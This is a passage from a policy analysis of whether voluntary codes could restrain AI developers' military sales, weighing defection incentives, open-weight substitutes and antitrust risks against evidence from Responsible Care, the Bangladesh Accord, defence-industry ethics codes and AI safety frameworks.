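A developer could not rewrite a joint code alone. If the code followed the Association's voting rules, the civil society groups could block any amendment, so a company that wanted to drop a limit would have to persuade organisations whose purpose is to defend it. The debate would also give employees and customers time to object.

The developer could still leave, but a good code would make leaving slow and public, for example by requiring six months' notice and a published reason. The developer then couldn't drop the rules by quietly changing a web page. It could also promise to keep to the rules in every contract it signed as a member, even after it left.

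A developer would have more to gain by leaving the code as more of its competitors followed it. Suppose all four developers with $200 million Pentagon contracts joined and refused a use that the Pentagon considered essential, and the Pentagon cancelled their contracts. The first to leave the code could bid for all $800 million. If it had been the only member, it would recover only its own $200 million by leaving. Cartels have the same weakness, because each member profits most by breaking an agreement that the others keep.

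Members might also weaken the code together. All the large American developers face the same military customer, which could press them all at once to drop one of the code's limits. The directors who represent companies could then tell the rest of the board that their companies would leave unless it removed the limit. Civil society directors could veto the change, but if the companies then left, the code would have no important members.

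### What the military could use instead

Even if every large developer joined a code and followed it, the military could get AI elsewhere. If the rivals that replaced Anthropic also refused, the Pentagon could use an open-weight model. These models usually trail the best closed ones, but some tasks, such as picking out place names from intelligence reports, do not require the best model.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's later control over it. A ministry can run the model on its own network, change its behaviour through further training, and keep it for as long as it likes. Some licences, like Meta's, restrict use, but in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under a standard open-source licence with few restrictions and no ban on military use. A code would have to cover such releases, because otherwise a member could refuse to sell a model for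 targeting and then publish one that did the same job.

Specialist defence companies are another substitute. Anduril's Lattice platform supports autonomous threat detection, intelligence analysis and threat response (Lubin, Opinio Juris, 2025). Anduril sells to militaries and security agencies, so it has few civilian customers who might punish it for leaving a code. Almost all the business it could lose (L in the earlier formula) would be with the buyers that might dislike the rules.

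Finally, a state can build its own system. In June 2024 the US Air Force launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for unclassified work. Training a leading model from scratch would cost a great deal and require researchers whom governments struggle to recruit, but adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper. As with Africa Corps, the work would continue inside the state, and there would be no company to certify.

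A developer's refusal to supply a model can do harm if the ministry replaces it with a less accurate one. Suppose 5% of the targets the original model proposes are wrong, compared with 10% for its replacement. If officers keep approving targets fifty at a time, each approval will let through an average of five wrong targets instead of 2.5. But a developer could use this argument to justify selling for almost any purpose, because someone else can usually do the work. Replacing a model also takes time, during which officers may have to examine targets themselves, and a ministry that prefers the better model has a reason to bring back separate approvals.

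### When a shared refusal becomes an illegal boycott

Antitrust law gives developers another reason to be careful about acting together. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. One company may generally choose its own customers, as the Supreme Court held in *Colgate* (1919), so antitrust law did not stop Anthropic from refusing the Pentagon's terms. But if several rivals agree to refuse the same customer, a court may treat the agreement as a boycott.

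Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Courts can treat boycotts either way, depending on who takes part, how much market power they have and what they want.

Good intentions are not enough to make a boycott legal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild inspected shops and had its own tribunal for violations. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if copying the dresses was unlawful. A body that inspected the makers of military AI and organised a refusal to supply offenders would look uncomfortably similar.

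A joint refusal to sell can violate antitrust law even when the customer is the government. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who defended poor people for fixed public fees refused new cases until the fees rose. Higher fees might well have improved their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court still ruled the boycott illegal outright, because the lawyers were competitors who had stopped work to raise their own pay.

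AI developers could point out that they were not asking for more money. In *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi by Black residents demanding equal treatment. But those residents were customers with a political aim, while AI developers are competing sellers. A shared refusal to support mass surveillance falls somewhere between a political boycott by customers and a commercial one by competitors, and a court would probably ask whether the refusal also helped the developers commercially.

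They might also argue that an unrestricted market in targeting software is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument in 1978 to defend its ethics code, which banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable, and that only Congress could make that exception.

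Agreeing on contract terms can be risky too. The major film distributors once agreed to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract that required arbitration. In *Paramount Famous Lasky* (1930), the court struck down that arrangement, even though arbitration is often sensible. The rule proposed for the targeting case would likewise require every member to insist on the same terms, including separate approval of each target.

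### Standards with open membership

Antitrust law treats standards more leniently. A published standard can help competition by showing buyers which products meet it, while leaving them free to buy others. Under a 2004 law, courts must apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop voluntary standards through an open and balanced process. If such an organisation notifies the authorities of its work, it also avoids the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. These protections cover the organisation, but not every company that takes part.

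In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a heater, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the heater's maker sue. An AI code could lead to similar lawsuits if its cloud company members agreed not to host models from uncertified developers.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing. The court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because no one had shown that the cooperative controlled anything the shop needed to compete. The body running an AI code could therefore expel members with less legal risk if uncertified developers could still sell. Giving clear reasons and a right of appeal would also help. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic pipe out of a building standard,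 and the court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. Separate votes for companies, governments and civil society, like the Association's, would make it harder to pack a vote this way.

The safest design would certify individual products or contracts, leaving each developer free to sell others without a certificate. A ministry that wanted separate approvals could buy the certified version, but a developer could still sell the uncertified version to a ministry that did not want them. The code would therefore inform buyers without limiting what members sold. A rule covering all of a member's sales would constrain the member more but would be easier to attack as a boycott.

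The American and British governments helped write the Code and wanted companies to follow it, so it never faced this difficulty in the same form. Developers could ask the US Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, whether it would challenge a proposed code, but its answer might depend on what the Pentagon thought of the limits, since both are part of the same government. The Defense Production Act offers antitrust protection for some voluntary agreements among companies, but these also need the government's approval. A specific exemption from Congress would be more secure.

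### Replacing the model in the targeting case

If the developer in the targeting case learned of the bulk approvals and suspended its model, as the code requires, the integrator could connect another developer's model to the same software. If every large developer belonged to the code, the integrator could install an open-weight model on the ministry's computers. Either way, the officers would use the same interface and could still approve fifty targets at once.

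The earlier proposal relied on two counts, one from the developer's model and one from the ministry, to reveal missing records. Monitoring would be worse with an open-weight model, because there might be no developer to arrange the first count or receive the second.

It would therefore make sense to put the main duties on the integrator as well. Its software could count proposed targets, whichever model produced them, and record how officers approved them. A ministry can switch models more easily than it can replace software that its officers have trained on and that connects to its other systems. The code could also require the integrator to leave out the batch button, which is the kind of design rule that Lubin's argument supports.

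The integrator has less reason than the developer to join the code. If it sells mainly to governments, a certificate would bring it little civilian business, and an uncertified rival could offer software that lets users approve targets faster. The ministry's own engineers could also write the software. It could be basic, since a list of targets and a button are enough to approve fifty at a time.

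## Where voluntary codes in other industries changed behaviour and where they did not

American chemical companies had a stronger reason to join their industry's code than an integrator would have, because their trade association made it a condition of membership. The association launched the code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so Bhopal hurt even careful companies.

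Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing their waste and emissions but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could remove a company that persistently ignored the code, but ten years after the code began it had never done so.

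### Members' emissions

American factories must report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the government every year, whether or not they have joined a voluntary code. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used these reports to compare members with non-members without relying on the industry association for data. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted emissions by toxicity. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than they estimated was normal for its size and type.

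The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers, the reverse of the usual selection effect. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain from a "smoke screen", their term for a code that made all its members look alike.

Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members after the code began. This result is less certain than the one about who joined, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. The study found no sign that the code improved members' performance, though it does not firmly show that the code made it worse.

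Over the same decade, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could have pointed to its own falling emissions as proof that the code worked, although non-members did at least as well. Non-members started to improve faster after 1990, while members did not, so King and Lenox raise the possibility that the code helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

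Simple comparisons could still understate the code's effect if the companies that joined found it unusually hard to cut pollution. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local officials put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, Dow may become more likely to join the code. If it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If the code works, pollution should fall at the Louisiana plant too.

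In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, did no better at cutting pollution than similar non-members. By some estimates, joining raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make it cheaper to cut pollution at another, which may not be quite true.

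The same two economists reached a more favourable result in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which found that joining Responsible Care made accidents less likely. One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to use other members' advice on preventing explosions.

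An AI code might likewise do more for accuracy, which customers want, than for separate approval of each target, which mainly protects other people.

A code can evidently protect an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one company did less damage to the others. Investors and the public may have had good reason to be reassured about accidents, even though the plants were no cleaner.

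### What outside certification added

By 2002 the association's members were arguing about whether to bring in outside auditors. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, progress had levelled off in some areas and few people outside the industry recognised or supported the programme. Regulations had also come to require most of what the code did, so the share of Responsible Care that went beyond them fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002.

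From 2005, every member had to get a certificate from an outside auditor. The industry and the code's basic aims stayed the same, so researchers could study what certification added.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants, and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

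Neither of the two studies, which share some authors but measured different outcomes, found the improvement that the auditors were supposed to bring. Certification may still have helped. Serious accidents are rare, so a small improvement could go unnoticed, and the studies cover only the first five or six years.

There are two likely reasons. The auditors certified management systems, as they do for security companies, and a plant can have a good system for managing emissions without emitting less. The code also demanded little more than the law did by then.

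### A regulator behind the code

American nuclear power companies set up a stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit plants and assess how well operators run them. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, which the institute could not do. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a plant. Each time the commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

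Rees studied only one industry and had no similar uninspected plants for comparison. Nuclear operators also had unusual reasons to cooperate. They were few, regulation limited competition between them, and another serious accident anywhere could have threatened them all.

Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely for military contracts. No regulator can stop a ministry from using a model. The nearest equivalent to the commission would be a legislature's auditors with access to classified records.

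### The Defense Industry Initiative

American military suppliers already have an ethics code. In the mid-1980s the press ran many stories about the Pentagon paying absurd prices for spare parts, and the department's inspector general was investigating 45 of its 100 largest contractors. President Reagan appointed a commission under David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and former deputy defence secretary, to study how the department bought weapons.

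The commission told contractors that they must "promulgate and vigilantly enforce codes of ethics", as quoted in *In Defense of Ethics*. In the spring of 1986, representatives of 18 contractors drafted six principles, which became the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct (ITCILO, *Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics And Conduct*). By the commission's final report that June, 33 companies had signed.

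Each company promised to have a written code of conduct, train its employees in it, and let them report violations without fear of retaliation. It also promised to monitor its own compliance with procurement law, disclose violations to the government voluntarily, share good practices with other members and account to the public. To meet the promise of public accountability, members answered a yearly questionnaire about their ethics programmes. The Initiative published the combined answers, so readers could learn how many members had a hotline but not whether a particular company acted on the calls it received.

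In the same year, a consultant offered to sell inside information about a bid to an employee of a defence contractor. The employee told investigators, who used wiretaps to uncover a large trade in such information among Pentagon officials, consultants and companies. The investigation, Operation Ill Wind, became public in 1988 and led to more than 60 convictions, including that of Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy. One contractor, Unisys, agreed to pay up to $190 million.

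Much of the bribery began before companies signed the Initiative, so the prosecutions do not prove that it failed. But an informer and wiretaps exposed the scheme, rather than the monitoring and self-reporting that the companies had promised.

Self-reporting did not become much more common over the next twenty years. The Initiative still had 45 signatories in January 2003, according to NDIA's *Self-Governance Remains Imperative*. But in 2007 the Justice Department complained that few contractors had accepted the Pentagon's invitation to disclose suspected fraud, and asked for a rule requiring them to.

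Since December 2008, a federal rule has required contractors to tell the government if they have credible evidence of fraud, bribery or certain other crimes connected with a federal contract. If senior managers knowingly fail to do this, the government can bar the company from new contracts. After the rule took effect, the Pentagon's inspector general received many more disclosures. Cautious lawyers may have reported some trivial matters, but the increase suggests that companies had previously left a good deal unreported.

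The Initiative still had some influence. Its members had adopted written codes of ethics twenty years before the government began to require them for larger contracts. A voluntary code can show that a rule is practical before a government makes it compulsory. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, with audit requirements in government purchasing and stricter ones for defence.

Of the codes compared here, the Initiative is the closest to one for AI suppliers, since the customer is the same. The comparison is discouraging because the Initiative had the big advantage of a customer that wanted reports. Fraud costs the Pentagon money, so it wanted suppliers to report their own, yet it still had to force them to. In the targeting case, a supplier that reported bulk approvals would be reporting its customer's conduct instead of its own, and the customer might not want such reports.

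### The certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Many could not escape because of barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a workplace standard owned by Social Accountability International, an American non-profit.

SA8000 sets minimum conditions for workers, including safe buildings and protection from fire, as well as requirements for management systems, so its auditors should have checked the exits as well as the paperwork. The Italian certification body RINA issued the certificate after a local firm carried out the audit, and it denied responsibility for the deaths. A Pakistani court later found that extortionists had started the fire deliberately, but that does not explain why people could not get out.

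Buyer demand did not make the factory safer either. The factory's main customer, the German clothing chain KiK, had asked for audits and received reassuring reports. KiK could have threatened to move its orders if the exits stayed locked, but it relied on auditors whose reports the workers could not read, and the factory needed only to satisfy those auditors.

The fire shows that an auditor can certify a building with an obvious and deadly fault, just as auditors of security companies overlooked missing complaints procedures. One factory is not enough to judge how well SA8000 works in general. Thousands of certified workplaces have never had a disaster, and some may be safer because of the standard.

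### The Bangladesh Accord

Seven months later, on 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Private auditors had visited some of the clothing factories inside, but nobody had asked them to judge whether the building was sound. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international trade union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

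The Accord differed from earlier codes in four ways:

- **The buyers signed it.** More than 200 brands eventually joined. They promised to stop ordering from a factory that refused to make repairs, and to ensure that factories could afford the work.
- **The buyers paid the inspectors.** Large brands contributed up to $500,000 a year, so the engineers did not depend on the factories they inspected.
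- **The reports were public.** Anyone could look up a factory, see its faults and check which ones it had fixed.
- **The promises were enforceable.** The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result.

The Accord covered about 1,600 factories with more than two million workers. Engineers found more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,100 or so factories they inspected, about 70 per factory. When the agreement expired in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the faults found in the first inspections. They had removed locks from exits and strengthened some buildings, although expensive work such as installing fire alarms took longer.

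The unions used the Accord's arbitration process twice, in 2016, accusing two brands of not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled on terms that kept their names secret. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

The repair figures come from the Accord's own engineers, and factories did not join at random. Those that supplied large foreign brands may have been richer and better managed than others. But most of them probably would not have made the repairs without the Accord. Many of the hazards had remained despite years of ordinary audits, and factories under the Bangladeshi government's programme made much slower progress.

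The Accord did not set wages or working hours, and it did not cover factories that supplied only other buyers. Its inspections did not include boilers, and in July 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory in the programme, killing 13 people. Several large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign and formed a separate group with weaker obligations. Bangladeshi factory owners and the government resented foreign control, and in 2020 a local body with factory owners on its board took over the inspections.

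An AI code on this model would need military customers to sign it. Allied defence ministries could promise to buy targeting software only from suppliers that provided the approval figures, pay the auditors jointly, and accept arbitration if they broke the promise. Governments rarely let outsiders rule on how they fight, so they would probably reject arbitration.

They would also need a substitute for the unions, which could bring cases on behalf of clothing workers and knew which factory doors were locked. People living near military targets have no part in negotiations with the army that may bomb them, and they cannot see how officers approve an attack. Humanitarian groups could represent these people, but only if the agreement gave the groups access to the auditors' findings.

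### The argument about multi-stakeholder codes

Clothing, mining, farming and technology all have bodies that bring companies and civil society groups together to set standards, often with governments. In July 2020 MSI Integrity, an American non-profit, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 of these bodies based on about ten years of research. It concluded that the bodies could be useful places for companies and their critics to talk and learn, but were not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or getting them a remedy.

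Many of the reasons also applied to the Association. Companies had too much influence, monitoring was weak, and complaints procedures rarely led to compensation. Most boards included civil society groups, but only about one in eight included people from the communities the companies affected. MSI Integrity also warned that governments might treat a voluntary body as a reason not to pass laws.

Defenders of these bodies replied that the review grouped organisations that had inspectors and penalties with others that had neither. They also thought it unfair to expect a voluntary body to deliver justice that courts and governments had failed to provide. In some countries, a weak code is the only oversight available.

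The defenders have a point about the evidence, because MSI Integrity mostly examined how the bodies were designed and did not measure whether member companies behaved better than they otherwise would have. But the bodies had usually not measured this either, although some had existed for twenty years. It seems reasonable to expect some evidence from an organisation that claims to improve companies' conduct.

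### AI companies and the White House commitments

The first large test of voluntary promises by AI companies came from the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards people who report faults in its AI systems. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

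The average score was 53%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of the largest developers, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The forum's members are also the richest companies and publish the most about their models, and these differences could explain the whole gap without any effect from membership.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 23%, only because it scores Palantir zero in the text and 100% in the tables. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report faults, at 34%. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies got these points largely because they made no such models.

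These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company can get full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignores, and no credit for guarding its weights well if it keeps its methods secret. The questions do not cover limits on military use. Wang and colleagues could not determine whether companies did anything because of the commitments, and they recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed.

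### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. They would publish frameworks explaining how they would test their models for severe risks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what they would do if the risks became too great. Four more companies joined later. Twelve published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

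*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low scores. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its word.

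The companies have also kept rewriting the frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions. When companies changed the substance of an existing commitment, 75% of the time they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. But they also added 173 new commitments.

Readers often could not learn about these changes from the companies' own explanations. When companies explained a revision, they left out 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it removed the figure of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Companies were more open about changes that strengthened a commitment than about those that weakened one.

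Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding for this study, including for Anthropic's own documents, and no one but Zhu coded the changes independently. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but Zhu published the passages behind each decision, so anyone can check the coding.

An AI code could easily adopt Zhu's proposed remedy of making companies list every change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Publishing a marked-up copy, as Anthropic has done for most of its revisions, achieves most of this. Requiring only a justification is not enough. California has required one for significant changes since January 2026, but the share of changes that companies failed to identify clearly did not fall.

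Experts reviewing the companies' broader conduct have reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked seven specialists to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to early June. The best grade was Anthropic's C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the promise depend on what their competitors did.

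A shared code could remove that excuse, because each company would know that the others had accepted the same limit. But the Seoul promises were also shared. No overseeing body could object when a company changed its framework, and companies that never published one faced no penalty.

### Comparing the cases

The table summarises each case. "Buyer demand" means that customers made the code, or an equivalent, a condition of doing business.

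| Case | Outside audit | Publication | Penalty | Buyer demand | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Not required | Emissions, under a separate law | None in practice | Little | No faster cuts in pollution; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes, of management systems | Emissions, under a separate law | Possible loss of membership | Little | No measurable further improvement |
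| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes, by the institute | Mostly confidential | Regulator could close a plant | None | Lower risk of accidents, according to Rees |
| Defense Industry Initiative | Not of conduct | Combined answers only | None for failing to disclose | Encouraged by the Pentagon | Few voluntary disclosures |
| Disclosure rule of 2008 | Government investigators | Mostly confidential | Exclusion from contracts | Compulsory | Many more disclosures |
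| SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | Yes, under a private certificate | No | Loss of certificate | Yes, for audits | More than 250 deaths weeks after certification |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes, paid for by buyers | Yes, for each factory | Lost orders; arbitration against brands | Yes, for repairs | About 85% of initial faults fixed in five years |
| White House commitments | No | Left mostly to companies | None | None | Average disclosure score of 53%; effect on conduct unknown |
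| Seoul frameworks | Not required | Yes, but changes often unclear | None in the pledge | None | 12 of 20 companies published; most traced changes were weakenings |

Responsible Care provides the best evidence about a single feature of a code, because the industry association added outside certification to an existing code and researchers could compare members' plants with similar plants outside the association. That evidence is negative, and together with Ali Enterprises and the studies of certified security companies, it makes a fairly strong case that an outside audit is not enough by itself to change behaviour.

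Identifying what does work is much harder. The Accord combined independent engineers, public reports, enforceable promises and committed buyers, and it followed a disaster that shocked the world. Nobody can tell from one case which of these mattered most. The nuclear institute kept most of its findings confidential and apparently still succeeded, so publication may not be essential where a regulator can see the results.

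In the three cases with the clearest improvement, the nuclear regulator, the Pentagon or the clothing brands could take away a firm's business. KiK had the same power over Ali Enterprises but asked for a certificate, whereas the Accord's brands asked for repairs and let the public check them.

Even this pattern rests on little evidence. Four features that can each be present or absent make sixteen possible combinations, but the table has only nine rows, and two of those describe the same programme at different times. The cases also differ in what inspectors could check. An engineer can test whether a factory door opens, but the Global Network Initiative's assessors could not examine secret government orders. Inspectors under a military AI code would face limits closer to the Initiative's, so the Accord's success supports such a code less strongly than Responsible Care's failure counts against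 relying on certificates.
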